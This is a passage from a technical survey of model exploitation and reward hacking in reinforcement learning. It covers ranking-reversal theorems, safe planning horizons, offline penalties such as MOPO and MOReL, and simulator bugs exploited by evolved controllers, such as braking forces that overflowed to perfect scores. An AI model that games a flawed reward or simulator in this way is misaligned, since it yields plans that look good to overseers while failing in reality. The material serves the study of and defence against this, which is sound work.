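| Policy | Simulated return | Real expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Walk around both ponds | 12 | 12 |
| Cross only the eastern pond | 11.9 | 11 |
| Cross only the western pond | 11.5 | 11.5 |

The simulator is right about each pond on its own, but it ranks the last two policies in the wrong order. It would rank them correctly only if it captured exactly how much worse one crossing is than the other.

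The proof puts this observation in geometric terms. Each policy is a point on a map, with one direction for each probability that can change. The simulated return and the real return are the heights of two landscapes over the map. At every point, each landscape has an arrow showing the direction in which it rises fastest. There are three possibilities for how the directions of the two arrows compare.

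1. The arrows point in different directions that are not exactly opposite. Then some direction leads uphill in the simulator and downhill in reality. A small step forwards and a small step backwards along it give two policies in opposite orders. With the ponds, crossing the eastern one 10 percentage points more often and the western one 10 points less often raises the simulated return by 0.04 and lowers the real one by 0.05.
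2. The arrows point in opposite directions. Any step along either arrow gives a reversed pair.
3. The arrows point in the same direction wherever both exist. Then the two rankings must agree everywhere.

The third case needs the longest argument because the arrows may be aligned only in the small region that the policy set is known to contain. Alignment there implies alignment everywhere, because a policy's return is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities. Bhamidipaty and colleagues then show that any two policies with the same simulated return are joined by a path along which that return stays constant. Since the arrows are aligned, the real return also stays constant along the path. Policies with equal simulated returns therefore have equal real returns, and a policy with a higher simulated return has a higher real return, so the simulator is equivalent. A simulator that is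 not equivalent must fall under one of the first two cases somewhere.

Restricting the search to sensible policies does not rule out a reversed ranking. The theorem still applies to policies within any fixed margin of the best return, and to policies that take their most likely action at least, for example, 99% of the time, because action probabilities can still vary slightly within both sets. However, the theorem gives no minimum size for the reversal, and among policies whose simulated returns are within 0.1 of the best, those returns can differ by at most 0.1.

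### Reward hacking and finite lists of plans

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, had proved a similar theorem about rewards. In their setting the dynamics are correct, but the agent optimises a stand-in for the true reward. They call the two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. On any policy set with an open subset, two reward functions are hackable unless one is trivial or the two are equivalent.

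The 2022 proof uses visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The return is the sum of the visit counts times the rewards, so it is linear in the counts. The proof relies on the counts staying the same when the rewards change. Changing the dynamics alters the counts, so the proof does not carry over to simulators. The argument with the two arrows covers both kinds of change and includes the 2022 theorem as a special case.

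Any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking. In the pond example, we can keep the real ice and define a reward that is positive for visits to states the shortcut reaches more often than the safe route, and negative for visits to states it reaches less often. An agent with a perfect model of the physics would also choose the shortcut under this reward. But the reward is artificial, and the practical fix is still to measure the ice.

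A wrong reward can cause ranking errors that no error in the dynamics can reproduce. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes a task with two states, equally likely at the start, in which a different action earns the reward in each. Whatever the dynamics are, a policy that always takes the rewarded action ranks first, one that takes the same action everywhere ranks second because it earns rewards in only one state, and one that never takes the rewarded action ranks last. An error in the dynamics therefore cannot reverse any pair, but a wrong reward function that rewards the opposite actions would reverse all of them.

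This example also matters for planners that choose from a finite list. Skalse and colleagues prove that for almost any finite list and any true reward, there is a different, non-trivial reward that turns some preferences into ties, or ties into preferences, and reverses none. The proof also requires that the visit counts not all lie on one line, a condition that Bhamidipaty and colleagues supply. Simulators have no such guarantee. In the two-state task, every simulator gives the same ranking, so none differs only in its ties. A finite list can therefore be entirely safe, as in that task, or contain a reversal, as the table of pond policies does. Nobody has found a simple general condition that separates the two cases.

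### The safe horizon

Small reversals are almost unavoidable, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues ask when large ones are unavoidable too. They count a reversal only if one policy's return is higher than the other's by more than ε in the simulator and lower by more than ε in reality. Here ε is a tolerance in units of return, whereas in the first section it was a one-step prediction error. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1.

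The result also depends on δ, the worst error in the simulator's transition probabilities. It is the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states for any state and action. If the ice really has a 50% chance of holding and the simulator puts that chance at 90%, δ is at least 0.4.

The derivation starts from the simulation lemma, which limits how far a policy's simulated return can lie from its real return. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved it for an algorithm that has to decide when it has visited a state often enough to plan with it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the tightest possible version. They follow one policy in both worlds and track how much the two probability distributions over states overlap. Each step preserves at least a share 1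 − δ of the overlap, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. In the worst case, one world pays 1 per step outside the overlap and the other pays nothing. Adding this up over time, with h = 1/(1 − γ) for the effective horizon, gives a maximum error of

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

Now suppose that a reversal exceeds ε in both worlds. Its two margins add up to more than 2ε. The same sum equals the simulator's error on one policy plus its error on the other, and neither error can exceed B. So B must be larger than ε, and no such reversal exists if B is at most ε. Setting B equal to ε gives a quadratic equation in h, whose positive solution is the safe horizon:

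H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. The tolerance equals the most the agent can earn in one step.

| Worst-case error δ | H for ε = 0.1 | H for ε = 1 | H for ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 25.4 |
| 0.001 | 10.6 | 32.6 | 73.7 |
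| 0.0001 | 32.2 | 101.0 | 226.6 |

For ε = 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ, so planning about ten times as far requires a simulator a hundred times as accurate.

A small example shows that any longer horizon can be unsafe. A robot earns 1 per step for as long as it works. One path is harmless, and the other has a 1% chance per step of wrecking the robot for good. The simulator swaps the two paths' risks. At an effective horizon of 11, the harmless path is actually worth 11 and the dangerous one 10, but the simulator ranks the dangerous path higher by exactly 1. At a horizon of 100, the actual values are 100 and about 50, so the robot loses about half its return because of the same 1% error.

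Older versions of the simulation lemma give much looser limits over long horizons. With δ = 0.1 and a horizon of 100, the usual formula allows an error of up to 990, although no policy can earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr trace this to a recursion that adds more misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1. Their version limits the error to about 91.

The tolerance ε excludes some errors that matter to anyone who approves plans. A misranked pair does not count if the simulator puts the wrong one ahead by only a tiny margin, even when the real returns are far apart, but a planner takes the top score however small its lead. Lobel and Parr show that the simulator's best policy can fall short of the truly best one by at most twice B. At the safe horizon of 11 steps, the guaranteed limit on the loss is therefore 2, not 1.

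### Planning less far ahead when data are scarce

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, had already shown that an agent with a model learned from few data can do better by planning less far ahead than it actually cares about. Let h_true be the horizon that matters and h the shorter one used for planning. With rewards between 0 and 1, their limit on the loss is

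(h_true − h) + 2h² √(ln(2SAP/p) / 2n),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of observations of each action in each state, and p is the chance that the limit fails. P is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon h under some dynamics.

The first term is the loss from planning too few steps ahead, and the second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. A longer planning horizon shrinks the first term and raises the second, partly because more policies can then be optimal. With 10 states, 2 actions and no look-ahead, only one policy can be optimal if each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward. With a long enough horizon, at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies can be optimal, so errors in the model can make more of them look best.

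Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems of that size with a true discount factor of 0.99. The agent learned each model from 5 to 50 recordings of ten random steps. On average, the best discount factor for planning stayed below about 0.65, an effective horizon of under three steps, and rose with the amount of data. An agent can choose this factor without knowing δ by planning with one part of the data and scoring the resulting policy in a model built from the rest. This procedure came close to the best fixed choice at every data size. It can't detect a fault that all the recordings share, such as a badly calibrated sensor.

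Later experiments also favour moderate horizons. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the planning horizon on four simulated control tasks and reports the best results at 6 to 14 steps. At 20 steps, three of the tasks lost between 8.8% and 85.8% of their return at the standard setting of 6. The 6-to-14-step range includes the 11 steps of the worked example, but the match means little without a measured δ. A short horizon is also risky because the planner can miss a later failure, as it did when the hopper fell just beyond its 20-step forecast.

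### From a reversed pair to a bad proposal

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but a planner may never act on it. In the example with two ponds, the simulator misranks the two policies that cross one pond, but the agent will propose walking around both ponds, which is the best policy in both worlds. The error matters if the battery allows only one detour, because the agent then crosses the eastern pond and loses 0.5 compared with crossing the western one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their theorem, noting that a reversal matters less if a search is unlikely to find it.

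*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) shows that finding the policy whose return a simulator misjudges most is a reinforcement learning problem, with the simulator's one-step error as the reward. An ordinary planner searches for the highest predicted return, so it may never find that policy. Dann and colleagues use the error search to decide where a simulator needs more data, which cut prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in their control experiments.

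Bakshi and Bose measured this effect with their learned reward scorers, which the general theorem also covers. On most tasks, varying the demonstrated plan lowered the true return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations on average, and picking the top-scoring variation recovered only part of that loss. On the window-opening task, where search helped, the variations lowered the return by only 0.33 standard deviations, and picking the top-scoring one then raised it by 0.7 to 1.0.

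The size of a reversal is also hard to predict from δ. Bhamidipaty and colleagues worked out the largest reversals for some three-state examples with an effective horizon of 10, where no policy can earn more than 10. The largest reversal was 0.66 in an example where δ was 0.81, but 4.35 in another where δ was only 0.64. The safe-horizon formula allows reversals of more than 8.5 in both.

For a doctor or grid operator, a more useful test may be whether the proposed plan does worse than current practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking this way, as optimisation that makes the true reward lower than under a chosen base policy. By that standard, a shortcut worth 5 is harmful if the robot currently takes the safe route worth 6, but an improvement if it currently takes a route worth 4.

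### Why δ is hard to know

Calculating a safe horizon requires knowing δ, which is a maximum over every state and action, including those that nobody has tried. Even a single probability takes many trials to estimate. If the ice holds about half the time, it takes around 9,600 crossings to estimate that probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

In addition, δ does not depend on how far a wrong prediction is from the actual outcome. If a table top is divided into cells one millimetre wide and a simulator always places the robot's hand one cell too far to the left, it never predicts the right cell. Then δ is 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is two steps, just as it would be if the error were a metre. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recommends the Wasserstein distance because it grows with the distance between the predicted and the actual outcome. Some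 errors do not matter at all, such as leaving out a television showing static in the background, an example from Dann and colleagues. This omission does not affect the evaluation of any policy that ignores the screen.

Developers usually measure average error on recorded data, which can be small while δ is large. A simulator may be right 99% of the time and wrong about one transition that a policy can visit repeatedly. A lower average error does not guarantee better plans either, as *VPFlow* also found. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on a navigation task, and the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst at reaching distant goals. However, the versions also differed in how much history they took as input, which may explain the result instead.

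Average error supports a weaker guarantee. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second form of the simulation lemma that replaces δ with two quantities: the model's average error on the recorded data, and the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that produced those data. A planner can keep this difference small by proposing only plans that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

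## Planners that learn from fixed logs and penalise unfamiliar actions

Staying close to recorded behaviour matters most when the agent can never collect more data. In their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define this setting as one where the agent learns only from data collected earlier. Hospital records and driving logs are typical examples. This is the hardest setting for planning in a simulator, because no new trial can correct an inflated prediction.

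Suppose a firm's robots crossed the pond 300 times last January, when the ice was thick, and never in March. A world model trained on that log may predict that a March crossing is safe. If an agent can act on the prediction, it falls in, and the accident enters the training data, where it can correct the model. An agent that has only the log never gets that correction. It also can't use most of the fixes from the earlier cases, because they depend on new data. WoVR recorded new attempts, and Dreamer agents keep adding real experience.

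An agent that learns from a fixed log also has to reverse one use of a common warning sign, disagreement among several models trained on the same data (an ensemble). In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues reward agents that can still explore for visiting states where the ensemble disagrees, because a visit yields the missing data. They also discard imagined rollouts in which too many states show unusually high disagreement. An agent with a fixed log cannot collect the missing data, so only the second use remains, and the agent has to avoid states where the models disagree.

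### Probabilistic ensembles and short rollouts

The main tools for planners that learn from fixed logs came from work on agents that could still run trials. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, a planner that separates chance in the world from model uncertainty. Each of its five networks predicts the next state as a bell curve, whose width represents chance. Each network trains on its own random resample of the data, so their predictions tend to differ where data are scarce, and the differences between their predictions represent model uncertainty.

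To score a plan, PETS starts many simulated copies of the current state, assigns each copy to one of the networks, and draws the copy's next state from that network's bell curve. The plan's score is the average return over the copies. An error in only one network inflates the returns of only about a fifth of the copies. On a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, PETS matched Soft Actor-Critic, a leading method without a world model, with an eighth of the data. Chua and colleagues warn that the width of a network's bell curve can take any value for inputs unlike the training data.

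*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) presents MBPO, a method that limits how far errors can build up. It runs many short rollouts instead of a few long ones, starting each from a recorded state, and trains a policy on the results. On the simulated hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps produced worse policies, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

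Janner and colleagues found little model exploitation. Predicted and real returns agreed closely on the hopper, and on the other tasks the predictions tended to be too low. Their theory guarantees that the real return is at least the predicted return minus a correction for model error and policy changes. But taken literally, this guarantee is best when the rollout length is zero, meaning the agent does not use the model at all. They justified short rollouts with measurements showing that the model's error grew slowly as the policy changed. In their experiments each new policy also gathered fresh data, which is impossible with a fixed log.

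### MOPO and the price of uncertainty

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) adapted MBPO to fixed logs by penalising the agent for uncertainty. Its derivation begins with an exact expression for the simulator's error on a policy, which is the predicted return minus the real return. This error equals a discounted sum over the steps of a simulated rollout. Each term is the real value of the state the simulator predicts next, minus the real value of the state that would actually follow.

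Nobody can calculate those differences without knowing the real environment. But suppose some function u(s, a) is always at least as large as the simulator's error for action a in state s. The agent can then train on the reduced reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where λ is the penalty weight. If λ is large enough, the return computed from r̃ can never exceed the real return, so the forecast errs only on the low side. The theory also supplies a value for λ. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it is 99.

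Write e(π) for the total discounted uncertainty that policy π meets in the simulator. The policy that MOPO finds then has a real return of at least

J_real(π) − 2λe(π)

for every policy π. One choice of π is the policy that produced the log. The simulator trained on that policy's data, so e(π) should be small, and the new policy should be at worst slightly inferior to current practice. Other choices of π show what the agent can hope to gain. It can match a much better policy if that policy keeps to states where the simulator is accurate.

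The guarantee holds only if u is a true upper limit on the error, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the u they use may not be. They set u to the width of the widest bell curve that any ensemble member predicts. Chua and colleagues describe this width as arbitrary when the input is far from the data, and it doesn't measure disagreement between the members. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as typically ensemble disagreement, which is true of many later versions but not of the original. Because u is only an estimate, Yu and colleagues leave λ to the user, who should raise it if u understates the error.

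They tested MOPO on D4RL, a standard set of logs from simulated robots. It includes three robots (the half-cheetah, the hopper and a two-legged walker) and four kinds of log for each:

- "random" logs come from an untrained policy;
- "medium" logs come from a partly trained one;
- "mixed" logs contain everything recorded while a policy was learning;
- "medium-expert" logs combine expert behaviour with weaker behaviour.

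The agent trains only on the log, and the researchers then measure its return in the physics engine that generated the log. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert performance. MOPO beat MBPO in 11 of the 12 combinations.

Two further tests required behaviour that was not in the log. In one, the log showed the half-cheetah running, but the new reward was for jumping. The best recorded run would have earned 1,809 under this reward, while MBPO earned 2,971 and MOPO earned 4,017. In the other, a four-legged robot had to run at 30 degrees to its recorded direction. The best recorded run would have earned 2,312, while MBPO earned only 14 and MOPO earned 2,531. MOPO, which uses the penalty, beat the best recorded run in both tests, so a penalty does not have to limit an agent to copying the log.

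### MOReL and the halting state

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, published at about the same time, draw a hard boundary. They train four networks that each predict the next state, and measure disagreement as the largest distance between any two predictions:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖.

If this value exceeds a threshold, the simulator ignores the prediction and moves the agent to an extra state called HALT. The agent stays in HALT permanently and receives a low reward at every remaining step. Any planner that maximises return in this altered simulator will learn to avoid unfamiliar actions, so the method needs no special planner.

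MOPO and MOReL treat a small unfamiliar patch differently. Suppose the only way to a large reward crosses one paving stone that no robot in the logs stepped on. MOPO subtracts the penalty λu once and lets the rollout continue, while MOReL ends the rollout at the stone, however large the reward beyond it.

MOReL's theory bounds how far the altered simulator can overestimate or underestimate a policy's real return. Let α be the worst error in the simulator's transition probabilities among the actions it treats as familiar, and let rewards lie between −1 and 1. Apart from any error in the starting state, the overestimate is at most 2γα/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, this is about 20, on a scale from −100 to 100. The bound is fairly loose even for an accurate simulator, for the same reason that the safe horizon in the previous section was short.

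Part of the loss compared with the best possible policy depends on when that policy would first take an unfamiliar action. If this happens after T steps, that part is at most 2γᵀ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, the limit is 73 when T is 100 but only 1.3 when T is 500. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method restricted to the log can do much better, because the log lacks the necessary information. Consistent with this, the return in their experiments fell from 3,642 to 2,354 when they replaced the log of a partly trained hopper with one of random behaviour.

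In the first tests, MOReL had the best average in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and log, while the next best method led in 5. A planner with the same kind of world model but no halting state did about as well as several older methods at first. On three of the four robots, however, its real return could drop sharply after a few hundred training steps, which suggests that it had begun to exploit the model. With the halting state, the predicted return never rose substantially above the real one, which may be the more useful result for a person who has to approve a plan.

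The table gives D4RL scores averaged over the three robots. The MOReL figures come from Kidambi and colleagues and the others from Yu and colleagues. "Copying" means imitating the log without planning.

| Log | Copying | MBPO | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 14.6 | 20.2 | 38.8 |
| Medium | 23.9 | 15.3 | 29.4 | 71.8 |
| Mixed | 20.5 | 39.8 | 53.2 | 61.2 |
| Medium-expert | 51.4 | 24.4 | 43.9 | 85.9 |

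It is less clear which part of MOReL produced these scores. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared the MOReL paper with its published code and found that the code has no absorbing HALT state. The penalty for halting also differs significantly, and the code calculates and tunes the threshold in a way the MOReL paper does not describe.

### Two plans and a penalty weight of 2

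An example shows what the penalty can and cannot do. An agent compares two plans with λ = 2, and for simplicity, each plan has a single total uncertainty.

| Plan | Predicted return | Uncertainty | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 2 | 70 − 2 × 2 = 66 |
| B | 95 | 20 | 95 − 2 × 20 = 55 |
| B, if the ensemble members share an error | 95 | 2 | 95 − 2 × 2 = 91 |

In the ordinary case the agent proposes plan A, although plan B has the higher forecast. The two plans tie at λ = 25/18 (about 1.4), so at λ = 1 the agent would have proposed B. A MOReL-style threshold of 10 applied to the same numbers would have ruled out B.

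Now suppose plan B crosses the pond in March. The ensemble members trained on the same January crossings, so they may all predict that the ice will hold. Their reported uncertainty for B falls to 2, and B wins 91 to 66. Raising λ does not help, because both plans now have the same penalty and B stays 25 ahead. The proposal also looks safer than one from an ordinary planner, because the score of 91 already includes a deduction for risk.

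### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

How well disagreement between world models warns of prediction errors depends on the situations and actions the planner considers. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well disagreement among five world models ranked their prediction errors. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027, or practically zero, when the actions were random. The signal also weakened as either the starting situation or the actions moved away from the training data, which is where a planner most needs the warning.

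Disagreement among predictors can rank errors well but badly understate their size. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, 2025) presents RWM-U, a MOPO-style method that trains policies for real robots from recorded data. It subtracts the disagreement among five predictors from the reward. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) tested the published model for a four-legged robot, the ANYmal D. Over 100-step rollouts, the length the method uses for training, disagreement ranked the errors well, with a correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one reported standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the 68% expected from a correctly sized estimate.

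A companion paper, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026), traces the shortfall to how the ensemble works. The five predictors share most of one network, so they can disagree only about what that shared part passes on. After each step, the software also averages their predictions and feeds the average back to all five, so their differences never build up along the rollout, although the errors do. When each predictor continued from its own prediction instead, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%.

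A larger λ can compensate for an uncertainty that is too small by a constant factor, but not for a shortfall that grows with every step, since a weight that suits step 5 is too low for step 100. Singh tried a separate correction for each rollout length, fitted on nine recorded episodes and tested on the tenth. This restored the 68% figure but not the 95% that should fall within two standard deviations, so the corrected estimate still gave the wrong frequency for large errors.

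The predictors' own bell curves were no better as a warning. The published training procedure draws a random sample from each curve and penalises its squared distance from the true outcome. Any width adds to that distance on average, so training pushes the width towards zero. (RWM-U computes this quantity but never uses it in the penalty.)

Singh's evidence covers one robot with one gait, and all the recorded data came from simulation. Singh also tests predictions under recorded commands, which is the easy case for disagreement according to *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*.

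Improving the predictions did not reliably improve the policies. Singh built a separate physics model of the robot and briefly retrained 18 copies of the published world model on data from it. All 18 predicted better than the original at one step and at eight, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed. In a secondary test, taking a policy already known to walk and running it inside each simulator was a good way to rank the simulators.

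### Good plans that look unfamiliar

An uncertain prediction can still be right. Kidambi and colleagues point out that their detector marks an action as unknown whenever the prediction's accuracy can't be guaranteed, even if the prediction is accurate. If plan B really is worth 95, the cautious agent in the example gives up 25 by proposing A, and nobody will notice the loss, as with other underestimates.

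Penalties can even prevent a planner from matching expert behaviour recorded in its log. On the hopper's medium-expert log, plain copying scored 111.9 and MOPO scored 23.7. This was the only case in which MOPO also did worse than MBPO. Yu and colleagues suggest that MOPO has a related weakness on the medium logs, because the actions vary too little for the world model to learn what other actions would do. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) repeats the general complaint that MOPO often fails in practice to recover expert-level performance from a log that contains it, although in theory a well-calibrated penalty should lead only to safe improvements.

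A developer would normally settle such a trade-off by trying several values of λ and keeping the best. That means running each resulting policy in the real environment, which learning from a fixed log is meant to avoid. Benchmark researchers can test the policies in the physics engine, but a hospital has no such engine for its patients. It could score them in the world model instead, but the penalty is there because that model can be wrong about unfamiliar actions.

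### Failures with perfect dynamics

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a perfect simulator would solve the problem, as it would if simulator errors were the only cause. The paper replaces the learned world model in the standard procedure with the true dynamics and changes nothing else. Because a perfect model has no uncertainty, every penalty becomes zero, and methods that differ only in their penalties become identical.

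The table shows scores on four of the nine logs they tested. MOBILE was the strongest penalty-based method in their comparison, and RAVL is the fix they propose.

| Log | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
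| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

With the true dynamics, the penalty-based method lost more than 80% of its score on five of the nine logs. Its score fell much less on the half-cheetah.

The cause is the short rollouts that these methods inherited from MBPO. The agent also learns a value function, which estimates the future return from each state and action. It updates the estimate for one step by adding the reward to the discounted estimate for the next step. If rollouts last k steps, a state exactly k steps from the nearest recorded state can appear only at the end of a rollout. The agent uses that state's value to update the estimate for the step before, but it never takes an action from the state, so it never updates the state's own value.

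Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. Their value estimates start out arbitrary, and some are far too high. Training spreads these estimates back to earlier states, and the policy learns to seek the states with the highest ones. The estimates can then grow without limit, because nothing the agent experiences corrects them. The agent exploits an error in its value function, although every simulated step is correct.

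Two checks support this explanation. On the benchmark, the estimated values grew so large that they implied rewards of around 100 million per step, but rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10. Sims and colleagues also built a small task in which a point moves across a plane, with rollouts of 10 steps in episodes of 30. The standard procedure failed even with exact physics, but the agent learned the task when they inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training.

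RAVL applies pessimism to value estimates instead of the dynamics model. It trains several value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates in each update. The estimates differ most at edge-of-reach states, so the correction is strongest there.

States far from the log tend to be both uncertain and at the edge of reach, so a penalty on uncertain dynamics also keeps the agent away from badly estimated values. Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties worked mainly for this accidental reason, and that some failures blamed on model error had another cause. They limit the claim to benchmarks like D4RL, where learned models are already very accurate. With a poor simulator, model error and badly estimated values may occur together. The argument also fits MOReL less closely, since *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that MOReL's altered simulator was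 meant to avoid the need to shorten rollouts severely.

### The two defences in 2025 and 2026

Penalties and halting boundaries remain the usual starting points, and much of the recent work tries to measure uncertainty better. Qiao (2025), in *SUMO*, replaces the ensemble's estimate with a search-based one and reports better results with both penalties and halting boundaries. *UNIQ* (2026) observes that the scale of disagreement depends on the task, so the same value may indicate danger on one robot but mean little on another. It recalibrates the scale and applies the caution to value estimates, without a simulator. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts at a boundary, as MOReL does, but doesn't add a large negative reward.

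Other researchers question whether the agent should use a single fixed level of caution. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a set of policies that range from bold to cautious, then chooses among them in each state once the agent can act in the real environment again. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) drops the explicit penalty and uses long rollouts.

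Benchmark scores have risen considerably. In the comparison by Sims and colleagues, MOPO averages 70.3 over the 12 D4RL combinations and MOBILE averages 80.0, whereas MOPO originally averaged 36.7. They used a later version of the logs, so not all of the increase reflects better methods. D4RL also measures only a policy's return, so a method can score well while its forecasts remain much too confident, as the 4.6% coverage on the ANYmal D illustrates.

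### Surprise during execution

All these defences judge a plan before anyone carries it out. Another approach compares predictions with observations while the agent acts. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use a quantity that DreamerV3 already computes in training. Before each observation arrives, the world model assigns probabilities to the possible next internal states. After the observation, it assigns new ones. Surprise is the divergence between the two sets,

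surprise = Σ q log(q/p),

where p is the probability of a state before the observation and q its probability afterwards. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that the road ahead is clear. If the camera image changes that to 95%, the surprise is about 0.02. If the image changes it to 5%, the surprise is about 2.

Zollicoffer and colleagues use surprise to detect faulty sensors. When surprise is unusually high, their agent looks for a subset of its sensors whose readings better fit the world model's prediction, and ignores the rest. They randomly switch sensors off during training so that the agent learns to act without some of them. An agent with only one camera rejects any image that the world model cannot reconstruct well, and acts on the predicted state until a better image arrives.

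The agent was tested in a driving simulator and on simulated robot tasks, with added disturbances such as glare, blocked views and delayed images. As sensors failed, it generally kept more of its reward than the agents it was compared with. At least one sensor always worked in the tests with several sensors.

Surprise can expose an error that every member of an ensemble shares, because it compares predictions with what actually happens, not with each other. If all five networks wrongly predict that the ice will hold, their agreement hides the danger until the first crack. By then the robot is already on the ice. In medicine, the patient has already had the dose. Surprise therefore can't help a person who must approve a whole plan in advance.

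A high value also doesn't show whether the sensor or the world model is at fault. Zollicoffer and colleagues disturbed the sensors but left the world unchanged, so trusting the prediction was usually right. On the pond in March, the prediction is wrong, and an agent that discards whichever reading fits its prediction worst could ignore the accurate reading, the sound of cracking ice, and keep walking.

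Singh looked for other alarms that would work during a run. One candidate measured how quickly small differences grow inside the simulator, and another checked whether the predicted joint angles change as the predicted joint speeds imply. Neither worked, but both were good at ranking some groups of simulators before use.

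## Robot controllers that work in the physics engine and fail on the robot

The robots in the previous section's benchmark logs move in a physics engine, a simulator that engineers write by hand from the laws of motion. Engineers can read its equations, but a search may still find errors in them before the engineers do. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of surprising results from evolutionary search, the method that trained the Doom controller. Several of these results came from flaws in simulated physics.

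### Free energy from contacts and time steps

In 1994 Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of connected blocks, selecting those that swam or jumped best. The physics engine used Euler's method, which treats the rate of change at the start of each time step as constant throughout the step. This is accurate enough for ordinary motion, but errors build up when something moves fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The jumpers used a bug in the contact code that threw a creature into the air when it knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way.

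Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in an engine that saved computation by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots of only a few cells, with time steps so long that the bottom cells sank into the ground before the engine detected a contact. The engine then pushed the cells back up, and this free energy made the robots vibrate across the floor. The researchers increased the damping at the ground, set a minimum body size and changed the time-step rule.

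For someone who has to approve a plan, the most alarming case is the software Robert Feldt evolved in 1997 to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Braking forces too large for the simulator to store rolled over to zero, so programs that braked with enormous force received perfect scores for putting almost no stress on the aircraft and its pilot. Feldt became suspicious because near-perfect solutions to a hard problem appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

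Some of the stories Lehman and colleagues tell are about reward hacking instead of simulator errors. When Sims rewarded speed over the ground, creatures evolved to be tall and fall over. The engine simulated the fall correctly, so a more accurate engine would not have prevented this.

Friction errors are harder to fix than bugs, which a programmer can patch once someone has seen them. A physics engine with no bugs can still get friction wrong, because it needs a value for each pair of surfaces, and the real value changes with dust, wear and moisture. If the simulated floor has too much grip, a gait tuned on it will look normal in the simulation but slip on the real floor.

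### Noise and the reality gap

One early defence was to add noise to the simulation so that a controller could not depend on its exact details. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested this on the Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors. They measured how the real sensors and motors behaved, fitted a simulator to the measurements, and evolved small neural networks to avoid obstacles or drive towards a lamp. For each task, they did five runs with no noise, five with as much noise as they had measured, and five with twice as much.

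They then loaded the 30 controllers onto the robot and scored each out of 10 for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour. The table shows the average scores.

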